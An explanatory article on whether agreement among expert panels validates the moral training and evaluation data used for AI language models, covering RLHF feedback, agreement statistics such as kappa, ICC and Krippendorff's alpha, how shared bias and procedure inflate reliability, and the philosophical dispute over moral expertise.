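# Does agreement among experts validate moral training data for AI?

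## Why expert panels are used to certify moral data for AI

Normative training data are the examples, labels, rankings and scoring rules used to teach an AI model what is right, acceptable or well reasoned. Developers of language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, pay people to produce these data, sometimes including philosophers, clinicians and other professionals for difficult moral questions. An expert panel is a group that a developer picks for its members' professional training to write, rate or approve such data. If the members agree in their judgments of an item, the developer may cite this as a reason to trust the data. Whether it is a good reason depends on several assumptions that an agreement figure doesn't show.

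Panels also write tests of how models behave. Testing does not change the model, but test makers recruit, instruct and compare experts in much the same way as makers of training data, so a study of one kind of data is relevant to the other.

### How human judgments enter a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. At this stage, it tends to reproduce whatever the text contained, including harmful speech (Coyne, 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*). Developers therefore adjust it afterwards using human judgments.

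Suppose a user tells an assistant that a colleague has falsified a safety record, and asks what to do. A writer can compose an example answer, the reply the assistant should have given, for the model to imitate. A rater can instead compare two of the model's replies, one urging the user to report the colleague and one advising a private talk first, and mark the better one. Such preference rankings are the most common kind of feedback, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023). They take less effort than example answers, but they do not record how much better the preferred reply was. A rater can also give a single reply a score or a label such as "harmful". Or an expert can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for scoring any reply. The rubric might add points for mentioning who could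 get hurt and deduct points for calling the colleague a criminal on weak evidence.

A single dataset often combines several of these. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) contains 1,350 pairs of replies, 1,150 for training and 200 for testing. Annotators marked whether each reply leaked private information, whether it omitted something, and which of the two they preferred.

Raters cannot judge every reply a model might give, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' verdicts. Casper and colleagues write each piece of feedback as y = f(H, x, ε), where x is the example being rated, H is a human whose wishes supposedly follow one consistent standard, and ε is random noise. Developers fit the reward model so that its scores match the feedback y as closely as possible across the whole dataset, then adjust the language model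 to make high-scoring replies more likely. A verdict on the falsified record can therefore affect the assistant's advice about a padded expense claim that no rater saw.

Some methods leave out the reward model and train on the rankings directly. In "constitutional AI", another model replaces the raters and applies principles that people wrote, so human judgment enters through the principles.

Mistakes in the original judgments are hard to catch after training, which is one reason to check the judgments beforehand. Developers usually test a reward model by training a language model with it and asking people whether they approve of the results. Casper and colleagues observe that human approval was also the training signal, so the test tends to fail in the same cases as the training.

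### Why developers turn to professionals

A developer can often check an answer in programming or mathematics mechanically, but no such check exists for whether the assistant ought to urge the user to report. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) argues that many moral questions have no single correct answer, because people may reasonably disagree about them. Still, of the 69 papers it surveyed on testing models' moral competence, 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference standard. These standards ranged from the answers of crowdworkers, whom researchers hire online for small tasks, to the judgments of experts.

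Crowdworkers can match experts at simple labelling, so the case for using experts rests on harder items. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists raters' preference for fluent but wrong answers as a common error in preference data, and expert labels as one remedy. Coyne gives a more general reason. Developers who treat raters' judgments as evidence about some fact need raters with the right knowledge, and may exclude people who lack it. Expertise adds nothing if developers only want to know what the public thinks, which requires a representative sample.

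Expert panels are also used because the datasets can be small. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which about 1,000 carefully selected examples were enough to adapt a model to a specialised field. A few professionals can produce that many, but any disagreement or slant among them then has a large effect on the model.

Mohammad, Detrow and Yu (2026), in *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models*, report that a growing number of AI labs have hired philosophers. Their tasks include drafting "constitutions" for models, according to InternetUA's *Етика за мільйони* (2026), a summary of an article in The Economist. The summary also mentions critics who suspect that companies mainly want to look responsible to regulators. Coyne also warns that a developer who can say "We had good reason to trust these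 experts" seems to hand over part of the responsibility for what the model does, even if the developer kept control of the answers.

### How a panel makes a label

The developer starts by recruiting people, either for variety or for conformity. Jafari and colleagues, who built a test dataset of replies about mental health, chose three psychiatrists with different specialities and theoretical outlooks. OpenAI sought conformity for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to Coyne, it applied a soft cutoff to raters who agreed with the researchers' own judgments less than 75% of the time.

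Next, the raters receive written instructions, and the wording determines which question they answer. Two of Coyne's examples, "Which best fits company policy?" and "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?", call for different judgments. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) explains that the Community Alignment dataset's 3,603 annotators, in five countries, were told to give their own opinions and not to apply an outside rubric. The psychiatrists, by contrast, shared a rubric that described every point on a five-point scale.

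Many panels then hold a calibration session, where members rate practice items, compare their scores and discuss the differences. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, cite a meta-study in which more intensive training was associated with higher agreement. They recommend training experts too, since experts may know the field but not the project. The psychiatrists' session lasted 90 minutes. Jafari and colleagues were wary of a longer one because prolonged discussion can lead experts to converge on a shared stance, and the ratings would then measure conformity.

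After calibration, the experts rate the items. They may work independently, each judging every item without seeing the others' answers. The psychiatrists did this, and they also did not know which model had written each reply. Experts may instead work in sequence, with one person writing or labelling an item and a second person checking it. Both methods can produce what people call agreement, but in independent rating it means that two people separately reached the same judgment, while in sequential checking it may mean only that the second person saw no reason to object to the first.

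When experts disagree, the developer has to turn several judgments into one label. The developer can take the majority's answer, average the scores, or use a statistical method that gives more weight to raters who seem more accurate. The disagreement can also be settled by discussion or by a senior rater's decision, which is called adjudication. Klie and colleagues reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets of all kinds. Among those that had to combine several people's labels, 34% used a majority vote, 14% had someone decide by hand, and for 46% the method was unknown. The missing information matters to users of the data because a label that all the experts initially agreed on looks the same in the finished file as one that a senior colleague imposed.

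Finally, the developer may publish an agreement figure. The simplest is a percentage. In *PrivacyAlign*, two annotators of the same item preferred the same reply 78.1% of the time. Other scores correct for the agreement that guessing alone would produce.

Jafari and colleagues write that most major papers on training from human feedback give no agreement statistics in their methods sections. They cite a survey by Casper and colleagues, which supports the claim only loosely because it doesn't count the papers that omit these statistics. Casper and colleagues quote agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three well-known papers, some between annotators and some between annotators and researchers, and ask developers to disclose how consistent their raters were. *TaP* (2025), which compares human and machine preference labels, gives 60% to 75% as the range that earlier work commonly reports. Jafari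 and colleagues may be right about most papers, but some of the best-known projects did publish agreement figures.

Klie and colleagues counted how papers on text datasets in general, up to 2022, estimated the quality of their labels. Of roughly 300 papers that used human annotators, 156 computed an agreement score, which was the most common method. Only 54 estimated how many of their labels were wrong.

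### Agreement, reliability and validity

Suppose a developer gives nine ethicists the case of the falsified record and asks whether the assistant should urge the user to report the colleague. All nine say yes. The developer enters "yes" in the dataset and notes that the panel was unanimous.

Agreement is how far the members of a panel give the same judgment on the same item, and here the nine ethicists agree completely. Reliability is broader and means how consistent judgments are across raters or occasions, whether or not they are right. If the same nine ethicists saw the case again a month later and split five to four, their first answers would have agreed without being reliable over time. Individual raters can also be inconsistent. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the typical annotator in PRISM, a preference dataset, gave scores at least 15 points apart on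 more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated. Because the prompts were not identical, some of those gaps may have been justified.

Validity is how well the data capture what they are meant to capture, called the target. For a moral label, the target might be moral truth, a professional standard or the public's values. Klie and colleagues treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity. They add that nobody can measure validity directly, so dataset makers use substitutes such as agreement. James (2026) likewise notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement scores, that annotators who follow oversimplified or biased guidelines can agree closely and still measure the wrong thing.

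A label can be wrong because of random error or shared bias. Random error affects raters separately. For example, one ethicist might skim the case and think the colleague merely filed the record late. Such mistakes tend to show up as disagreement, and a larger panel tends to outvote them.

Shared bias is an error or slant that panel members have in common, so it does not show up as disagreement. If all nine ethicists had learned from one casebook in which every worker who kept quiet caused a disaster, all nine might lean towards reporting, and the panel would be unanimous whether or not the casebook was right. James warns that homogeneous expert groups may reach high agreement while amplifying the biases they share. The feedback formula given earlier has a term for random noise but none for shared bias.

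### The inference from agreement to validity

Nine yeses do not by themselves make the label valid. A developer who relies on them is making an inference with five premises:

1. The panel agreed.
2. Its members are competent on this question.
3. They judged independently enough.
4. The agreement does not depend on how the developer presented the item.
5. They judged the thing that the data are meant to capture.

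Therefore the label is valid.

At best, the premises make a valid label likely but not certain, since nine competent people can all be wrong about a case. The agreement figure bears directly on only the first premise. Developers seldom argue fully for the others. Coyne finds that technical reports often give only a partial justification for choices about raters, or none at all.

For the falsified record, competence means skill in judging what the assistant should do, which may differ from knowing what philosophers have written about whistleblowing. Strict independence means that, given the right answer, one ethicist's error doesn't make another's more likely. The premise requires only "enough" independence, because nine members of one profession will always share some training and reading. The premise about presentation covers wording and order. The nine should still say yes if the item uses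 the phrase "informing on" the colleague, or if they read it straight after a case in which a report ruined an innocent person. As for the target, the developer may want the label to express what the public would accept from an assistant. Nine ethicists who worked out what morality requires of the user would then have answered a different question, however well they answered it.

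## What an agreement score measures

Some of the 78.1% agreement in *PrivacyAlign* could be due to chance, since two people who guessed would also match fairly often. If the annotators had only two options and chose each equally often, guessing would produce 50% agreement, so 78.1% is a little over halfway from guessing to perfect agreement. Several common scores make this kind of adjustment. They differ in what they adjust for, but all of them compare raters' labels with one another, not with the right answer.

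### Percentage agreement and kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two raters gave the same label. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give two reasons not to compare percentages across studies. First, raters match by chance more often when there are fewer categories. Two people who label at random will agree on half the items if there are two categories, but on only a third if there are three. Second, chance matches are more common when one category is much more frequent than the others.

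Cohen's kappa, a score for two raters, discounts the accidental matches:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed proportion of agreement. Pe is the proportion expected by chance if each rater labelled items at random but used each label as often as they really did. The top of the fraction is how much the raters agreed beyond chance, and the bottom is the most they could have agreed beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

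Suppose two ethicists judge whether 100 of an assistant's replies are acceptable. Both accept 90 of them. Of the other ten, the first ethicist alone rejects five and the second alone rejects the other five. The observed agreement, Po, is 0.90. Each ethicist accepts 95 replies and rejects five, so by chance they would both accept 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 of the replies and both reject 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The agreement expected by chance, Pe, is therefore 0.905, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

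Kappa is low here despite 90% agreement because the ethicists never both objected to the same reply. Their ratings therefore give no evidence that they can recognise an unacceptable one. If they had both accepted 45 replies, both rejected 45 and split on the other ten in the same way, they would still have agreed on 90%, but kappa would have been 0.80.

Most of the labels can still be correct when kappa is near zero. Artstein and Poesio point out that when one label fits nearly every item, raters can be right about most items and still get a low score. If the ethicists' 90 shared verdicts are correct, at least 90% of the dataset is correct. The doubt is about the few unacceptable replies, which may be the ones the developer most wants the model to avoid.

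In *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026), two trained annotators looked through 50 news articles for passages that exploit readers' cognitive biases. One annotator found appeals to popularity in three articles and the other in four. They agreed on 45 of the 50 articles, but kappa was only 0.23 because they had just one marked article in common.

### Scores for graded ratings

Panels often rate on a scale, where ratings of 4 and 5 disagree less than ratings of 1 and 5. Basic kappa treats both disagreements as equal.

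The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits graded ratings. It is the share of the variance in the ratings, meaning their spread around the average, that comes from differences between the items and not from the raters. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022), in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, write it as:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + error variance)

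The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) has several versions. If one psychiatrist scores every reply exactly a point lower than a colleague does, an ICC for "absolute agreement" counts the gap as error, while an ICC for "consistency" ignores it. Analysts can also calculate the ICC for one rater or for the average of several raters. The average gives a higher figure because individual errors partly cancel out. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, advise using the single-rater version if one person will do the real labelling, even if several people took part in the reliability test. This is relevant to AI projects, which commonly test agreement on a small sample and then have one annotator label each remaining item.

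Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. The analyst decides how much each kind of disagreement counts. Analysts often square the difference between two ratings, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings.

James treats alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two raters assign plain categories, but Artstein and Poesio's derivation shows that the two estimate chance agreement differently. Kappa uses how often each rater assigns each label, while alpha pools the labels from all raters. In *BAIT*, one annotator found "negativity bias" in 24 articles and the other in 11. Kappa was 0.47, and the same counts give an alpha of about 0.43.

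The table shows the usual thresholds. Artstein and Poesio trace the kappa thresholds to Landis and Koch, and the alpha thresholds to Krippendorff. The ICC thresholds are from Koo and Li.

| Score | What it adjusts for | Usual thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage agreement | Nothing | None |
| Cohen's kappa | Chance matches, given how often each rater uses each label | 0.41–0.60 moderate; 0.61–0.80 substantial; above 0.80 almost perfect |
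| Intraclass correlation | Rater error, relative to differences between items | Below 0.5 poor; 0.5–0.75 moderate; 0.75–0.9 good; above 0.9 excellent |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Chance disagreement, with weights for its size; allows missing ratings | 0.67–0.80 for tentative conclusions; 0.80 or more reliable |

These are conventions, and they conflict. A review of remote physiotherapy, *Digital physiotherapy assessment vs conventional face-to-face physiotherapy assessment*, lists another ICC scale on which 0.75 is already excellent. Krippendorff himself later called an alpha of 0.80 "a pretty low standard". Ten Hove and colleagues add that the agreement rating for a single dataset can range from poor to almost perfect depending on the coefficient, so researchers could search for the one that makes their method look best.

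The score also depends on the mix of items. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, imagines two people deciding which of 100 questions and 100 statements are offers. ("Would you like some tea?" could be an offer or a request for information.) Agreement beyond chance is only 0.06 for the questions and 0.19 for the statements, but 0.70 for the two sets together, because the raters can tell a question from a statement. Similarly, a moral panel could get a high score by separating requests for bomb-making instructions from requests for cake recipes, even if its members disagreed almost at random about whistleblowing. Conversely, Koo and Li note that a low ICC may mean only that the items were too alike.

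### How shared bias raises reliability

The ICC comes from classical test theory, which divides each score into a "true score" and random error. The name "true score" is misleading, because it refers to the average that a measurement would give over many independent repetitions. For a panel, that is the average verdict of an unlimited number of similar raters, so any slant they all share is part of the true score.

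To separate the slant from the truth, we can divide a rating into three parts:

rating = valid signal + shared bias + individual noise

The valid signal is the rating that the item would get if the rater captured the target perfectly. The other two parts are the error that all the raters share and the error that each adds alone. Call the variances of the three parts V, B and N, and assume that the parts are uncorrelated. Two raters of the same item have the signal and the bias in common, so the reliability of a single rater is:

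(V + B) / (V + B + N)

The correlation between a rating and the valid signal runs from 0, for no relation, to 1, for a perfect one:

√(V / (V + B + N))

Shared bias, B, appears in the numerator of the reliability formula but only in the denominator of the correlation, so more shared bias raises reliability and makes the ratings less valid.

A panel with variances of 4 for the signal, 0 for the bias and 2 for the noise has a single-rater reliability of 4/6, or 0.67, and a correlation with the signal of √(4/6), or 0.82. If the members had all learned from the casebook in which every silent worker caused a disaster, and this added a shared bias with a variance of 4, reliability would rise to 8/10, or 0.80, while the correlation would fall to √(4/10), or 0.63. The panel's reliability would go from "moderate" to "good" on Koo and Li's scale, although its ratings would be worse.

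Hiring more raters doesn't solve the problem. Averaging k raters divides the noise variance by k but leaves the bias as it was.

| Raters averaged | Reliability, unbiased panel | Correlation with signal, unbiased panel | Reliability, biased panel | Correlation with signal, biased panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
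| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

With nine raters the two panels look almost equally reliable, but the biased panel's correlation with the signal can never exceed 0.71.

These variances are invented. From a single panel's real ratings, a developer could work out V + B but not how much of that total is bias. The formulas also leave out any bias that is the same for every item. If every rater is exactly one point too harsh on every item, the shared error doesn't vary, so reliability and correlation stay the same even though every score is wrong.

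### Two reliable panels with unrelated ratings

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found two reliable panels that seem to have measured different things, though the task was not a moral one. The data came from *SummEval* (2020), a set of 1,600 summaries that 16 computer systems produced from 100 news articles. Three experts who had written papers or a thesis on summarisation rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Five crowdworkers rated the same summaries under the same instructions.

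Narayanan also had a language model score the summaries. Developers increasingly use models as automated judges, and often defend them by showing that their scores correlate with human ratings. For coherence, the experts' average rating had a reliability of 0.79 and the crowdworkers' had 0.83, so both panels passed the usual test. Yet across the four qualities, the model's scores had a mean correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. A developer might have accepted the judge based on the experts' ratings alone, but would have rejected it based on the crowdworkers'.

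A weak judge model doesn't explain why the correlation with the experts is higher than the correlation with the crowd. Narayanan tried six versions of the model, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest. From the smallest to the largest, the mean correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd never rose above about 0.05. The experts' average rating predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did.

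The crowdworkers weren't guessing, since one crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. But their ratings depended on which article a summary came from and hardly at all on which system wrote it. The experts' ratings did distinguish between systems, which was the purpose of the dataset.

The panels' average ratings for coherence correlated with each other at only 0.04. If two measures both correlate with the same thing at more than about 0.72, they must correlate with each other at more than 0.04. So if summaries have a true level of coherence, at least one panel's average correlated with it at about 0.72 or less, even though its reliability would have allowed a correlation of about 0.9. The reliability figures don't show which panel this was.

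The study used one dataset, one family of models and one wording of the judge's instructions for each quality. Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right, and could not identify the cause of the split. Expertise may explain it, but the experts also rated in two rounds and saw one another's scores in the second, while the crowdworkers rated once and alone. Panels rating moral questions might diverge more or less than these did. Few datasets can be used to check, because the comparison requires separate ratings of the same items from two groups. Of the 13 resources that Narayanan audited, only *SummEval* allowed this comparison for individual items.

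### How procedure can raise agreement

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Most of those who had managed annotation tried to reach high agreement and felt that outsiders would not accept their data without it. But several of them also said that high agreement does not imply correct labels.

The experts' second round of scoring in *SummEval* shows how much procedure can change an agreement score. After the first round, their alpha was 0.41, lower than the crowdworkers' 0.49. Experts then had to check any score that was more than two points from a colleague's when the other experts were within a point of each other, and they could see the others' scores. Alpha rose to 0.71. Some of the changes were probably corrections of plain mistakes, which was the purpose of the round. But *SummEval*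 acknowledges that the round could also pull scores towards the average, and reports that the experts were urged to remain critical. Either effect would raise alpha, so the increase alone doesn't show which one caused it.

Other papers besides *SummEval* do this. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), raters discussed and re-rated every summary on which any two of them had differed by two points or more. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) reports that alpha rose from 0.70 to 0.86 between two rounds, and presents the rise as validation of its evaluation framework. Better guidelines may have helped the raters judge the right thing, but the raters may also have picked up a shared habit from them.

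Discussion among panel members, whether in a calibration session or between rounds, can clear up a real misunderstanding, for example by establishing that "reporting" the falsified record includes an anonymous tip. It can also spread the most confident member's opinion to everyone else. Suppose the signal has a variance of 4, the noise has a variance of 6, and there is no shared bias. Single-rater reliability is 0.40. If discussion turns 4 of the 6 units of noise into shared bias, reliability doubles to 0.80, but a single rating's correlation with the signal stays at 0.63. The correlation for the average of nine raters falls from 0.93 to 0.70, because averaging reduces independent noise but not a bias that all the raters share.

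The standard methods for measuring agreement require raters to work independently. Artstein and Poesio write that if raters discuss their judgments or consult one another about problems, nobody can use the results to measure whether another group would reproduce them. Sequential review also fails this requirement. If a second ethicist reviews a colleague's 100 labels and changes five, the developer can report 95% agreement without having collected an independent second opinion.

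Adjudication guarantees agreement because it gives each item a single final label. An agreement score is therefore informative only if the developer calculates it before adjudication. Fettach and De Bie did this for *BAIT* and found a moderate average kappa of 0.53 among their annotators.

Developers can also remove disagreement by deleting the disputed items. Deleting the ten disputed replies from the kappa example would raise agreement to 100% and leave no reply that anyone objected to. Trying to calculate kappa would reveal the problem, because it is undefined when every label is the same. Fettach and De Bie made a milder cut earlier in the process, dropping types of bias that annotators could not reliably tell apart in practice rounds. That makes sense for a label that nobody can apply, but a moral dataset built this way would lose its most difficult distinctions.

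Dropping the dissenting raters also raises an agreement score. Narayanan notes that HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two datasets of rated chatbot replies, include only the three raters who agree most out of up to five. If five raters answered a yes-or-no question at random, this rule would still produce perfect agreement, since at least three of the five answers always match. The HelpSteer raters gave graded scores, so the effect is weaker, but the rule still inflates reliability. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers rejected large numbers of annotators, and refused to pay them, after widespread disagreement. The disagreement more likely came from unclear instructions or from items with too little information.

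Researchers can also raise agreement by asking a coarser question. Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Coding sentence by sentence was difficult, so the team switched to longer passages to raise agreement. As a result, a remark that a woman "wanted to have sex" counted once even if a lawyer repeated it several times, although the researcher believed that repetition makes it more damaging.

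### What low agreement rules out

A low score can still be a good reason to distrust a dataset. In the formulas above, the correlation between ratings and the valid signal cannot exceed the square root of the reliability, and it reaches that limit only if there is no shared bias. Ratings with a reliability of 0.25 therefore correlate with the valid signal at 0.50 at best.

With yes-or-no labels, if there is one right answer about the falsified record and nine ethicists split five to four, at least four of them are wrong. Developers who claim each item has a single right label therefore need to check agreement and should worry if it is low. This reasoning doesn't apply to a dataset like Community Alignment, whose annotators gave their own opinions, because two people can accurately report different opinions.

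The limit applies to the ratings the developer uses, which may be averages. If a single ethicist's ratings have a reliability of 0.25, the average of nine independent ethicists' ratings has a reliability of 0.75, which raises the limit on the correlation from 0.50 to 0.87. Low agreement between individuals is therefore less serious when the developer averages many ratings, provided that the disagreement is noise.

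Disagreement among raters may not be noise. Some raters disagree because they were careless and others because they hold settled, opposing views, but the term for individual noise covers both. Developers can better distinguish the two by asking the same people again after a few weeks, since careless answers tend to change and settled views mostly don't. They rarely do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, of which only 56 reported whether annotators agreed with their own earlier answers.

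## What moral experts are supposed to be right about

Until developers decide what the labels in a dataset should capture, they can't tell whether persistent disagreement among experts is a fault, or what unanimity shows. When nine ethicists say that an assistant should urge its user to report a falsified safety record, they might be right about what morality requires, what people would conclude after careful thought, what a profession's rules require, or what the people affected would want. These can differ, and the ethicists' agreement is much better evidence for some of them than for others.

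### Four targets for one label

A developer who wants the moral truth about the case has to assume that there is one. Peter Singer (2015), in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, recalls A. J. Ayer's opposing view that moral judgments express attitudes and so cannot be true or false. Even if Ayer was wrong, nine yeses support the label only to the extent that ethicists tend to get such questions right, and philosophers still argue about whether they do.

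The developer might instead want the judgment people would reach on reflection, after learning the facts, hearing the objections and making their moral beliefs fit together. Ethicists reflect in this way professionally, so their agreement is fair evidence of what people would conclude on reflection, provided the ethicists started from roughly the same beliefs as everyone else.

But reflection may not lead everyone to the same conclusion. Singer's best-known example is a child drowning in a shallow pond. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let the child drown to save an expensive pair of shoes, yet they don't condemn people who fail to save children in poor countries at a similar cost. Singer argues that these beliefs conflict, but admits that a person could resolve the conflict by revising either one, even by deciding that it is not wrong to leave the child in the pond. The falsified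 record may require a similar choice. A user who believes both that colleagues owe each other loyalty and that nobody should conceal a danger has to revise one of those beliefs. Nine ethicists might all revise the belief about loyalty, even if nine equally thoughtful factory workers would keep it.

Expert agreement is strongest as evidence of a profession's standard, provided the experts belong to that profession. Engineers largely write and enforce their own codes of conduct, so if nine safety engineers agree that an engineer who discovers a falsified record must report it, they are probably right about the standard. Nine ethicists would be describing another profession's rules, which the developer would do better to look up. Even a label that matches the standard perfectly can be morally wrong if the standard itself is wrong.

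Even the right professionals can agree on something outside their expertise. Fileva (2022), in *What Do Experts Know?*, considers epidemiologists who unanimously recommend a COVID-19 lockdown. Their advice depends partly on how infections spread, which they know about, and partly on how to weigh infections against lost jobs and depression, which their training doesn't cover. Fileva concludes that their unanimous advice might not even count as expert opinion. Likewise, the nine engineers may know better than anyone how dangerous the falsified record is without knowing how much the user should risk to expose it.

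The fourth possible target is the values of the affected public, including users, their colleagues and anyone whose safety depends on the record. What these people value is a factual question, and a unanimous random sample would be good evidence of the answer. If only 40% of the public wanted the assistant to urge a report, nine people drawn at random would all want this in about one of every 3,800 samples. Nine ethicists are not a random sample of the public, and they could easily be unanimous in a view that most people reject. A later section describes ways to ask the public.

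It is unclear what standard the panel should use to answer "Should the assistant urge the user to report?" Five of the ethicists might say yes because they think morality requires it, and four because they think most users would want it. The developer would record complete agreement even though the two groups had answered different questions.

### The dispute over moral expertise

In the mid-twentieth century, many leading philosophers denied that their training qualified them to tell anyone how to live. C. D. Broad wrote in 1940 that moral philosophers have no information about right and wrong that the public lacks. Singer (1972), in *Moral Experts*, replied that moral expertise is possible because working out what to do is difficult.

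Singer argued that good people could follow their society's moral code without thinking if it were perfect and undisputed. Otherwise, they have to think for themselves, and caring about doing right is not enough. A person wondering whether to eat meat would need facts about animals' capacity for suffering, farming methods, human health and the world's food supply. They would have to decide which facts were relevant, combine them with a moral position, and keep their liking for meat from biasing the result. Someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has plenty of time to gather information and think, should therefore reach a "soundly based conclusion" more often than someone without that knowledge and time.

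Part of this advantage has little to do with philosophy, since a developer could give any rater the facts about the falsified record and an afternoon to think. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, denies that having time is a mark of expertise, because expert cooks and chess players need less time than beginners. The remaining advantage is familiarity with moral concepts and arguments, and the dispute is mostly about whether this familiarity produces better verdicts.

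Singer listed five qualifications for a moral expert: sound reasoning, an understanding of moral concepts, knowledge of the main ethical theories, relevant factual information, and time to reflect. The Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath doubts that these reliably lead to correct moral judgments. She told Pierson and Gibert in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, that an undergraduate who paid attention in an introductory course could meet all five. Philosophy professors meet them to a far higher degree and still contradict one another on all kinds of moral questions, so some of the professors must be wrong.

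David Archard's objection in *Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts* (2011) does not depend on these disagreements. Archard argues that philosophers ultimately base even their most developed theories on common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people already know and live by. If so, as Mintz-Woo puts it, philosophers should hesitate to think that they can reach moral judgments that the public cannot. Archard allows that philosophers may be the only people who can develop these precepts into a full set of judgments, but he thinks that autonomy and democracy give philosophers reason not to want others to defer to them. Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!*, rejects the argument from common sense.

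A shared starting point does not rule out expertise. Everyone can count, but mathematicians know things about numbers that other people don't. Archard's argument is more convincing for easy cases, where nine ethicists may add little to what nine of the user's neighbours would say. In harder cases, the ethicists might reach a verdict that common sense rejects. Their reasons could justify the verdict, but on Archard's view their unanimous vote would not.

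Even if some people have better moral judgment, a developer still has to find them. McGrath's main worry is that we have no independent way to check who they are. A person who knows nothing about meteorology can tell which of two forecasters is more reliable by checking whether it rains. No similar check shows whether to trust Singer, a utilitarian, or Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant, when their theories give different answers. We have to rely on our own moral judgment, and as Pierson pointed out in the interview, people with poor judgment will then pick experts who share their mistakes. OpenAI's screening of InstructGPT raters had this weakness because it selected them by their agreement with its own researchers.

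In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath presents the issue as a puzzle for moral realists, who believe that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks. She does not conclude that there are no moral experts. If moral facts exist and are hard to discover, some people should be better at discovering them, and it should be normal to take their word, yet doing so seems odd. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* illustrates this with Luc, who believes that Tartu is in Estonia because a geography expert told him, and John, who believes that eating meat is permissible only because a supposed moral expert told him. Luc's belief seems reasonable, while John's seems suspicious. The paper argues that this is because John is deferring to an equal, which is suspicious in any subject. If that is right, a developer who knows all the facts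 about the falsified record, and still accepts "yes" only because nine ethicists said it, is in John's position.

There is some indirect evidence of who has good moral judgment. McGrath suggests that if you have often disagreed with someone and later come to agree with them, you have a reason to trust them where you still disagree. She also thinks it counts in utilitarians' favour if they were ahead of their time, as Jeremy Bentham was about animals and John Stuart Mill about women, though a fair test would compare their record with those of other schools. But both methods assume that our present moral views are correct, and neither would help a developer who has to choose nine people within a month.

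In *Our Epistemic Superiors in Moral Matters*, Lohmar tries to show that moral philosophers are more reliable than the rest of us on moral questions without using a track record. Lohmar argues that most of us would trust the answer we'd give after studying a moral question over the answer we'd give now. Moral philosophers have prepared even more thoroughly than our future selves would, so we should consider them more reliable too. But our future selves would start from our own moral beliefs, and a philosopher may not, which weakens the comparison. It supports using ethicists to learn where reflection leads more than using them to learn the moral truth.

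*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. Like Singer, the vast majority believed that moral expertise exists, and they thought that philosophical training and experience help people acquire it. They differed on what it consists of. They widely accepted that philosophers are better at analysing moral problems, but were more divided on whether philosophers are also better at judging them. Most still believed that philosophers are better at both, and many thought that the two abilities go together.

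The survey is good evidence of what philosophers believe about themselves but weaker evidence that they are right, because the respondents had a professional interest in the answer and, if McGrath is correct, no independent way to check it. Their answers also varied with age, involvement in public life and whether they worked in moral philosophy.

### Whether moral judgment meets the conditions for skilled intuition

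In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when to trust a professional's intuition, meaning a judgment that comes to mind without conscious reasoning. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions were often excellent. They agreed that two conditions must hold before an intuition can be trusted. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

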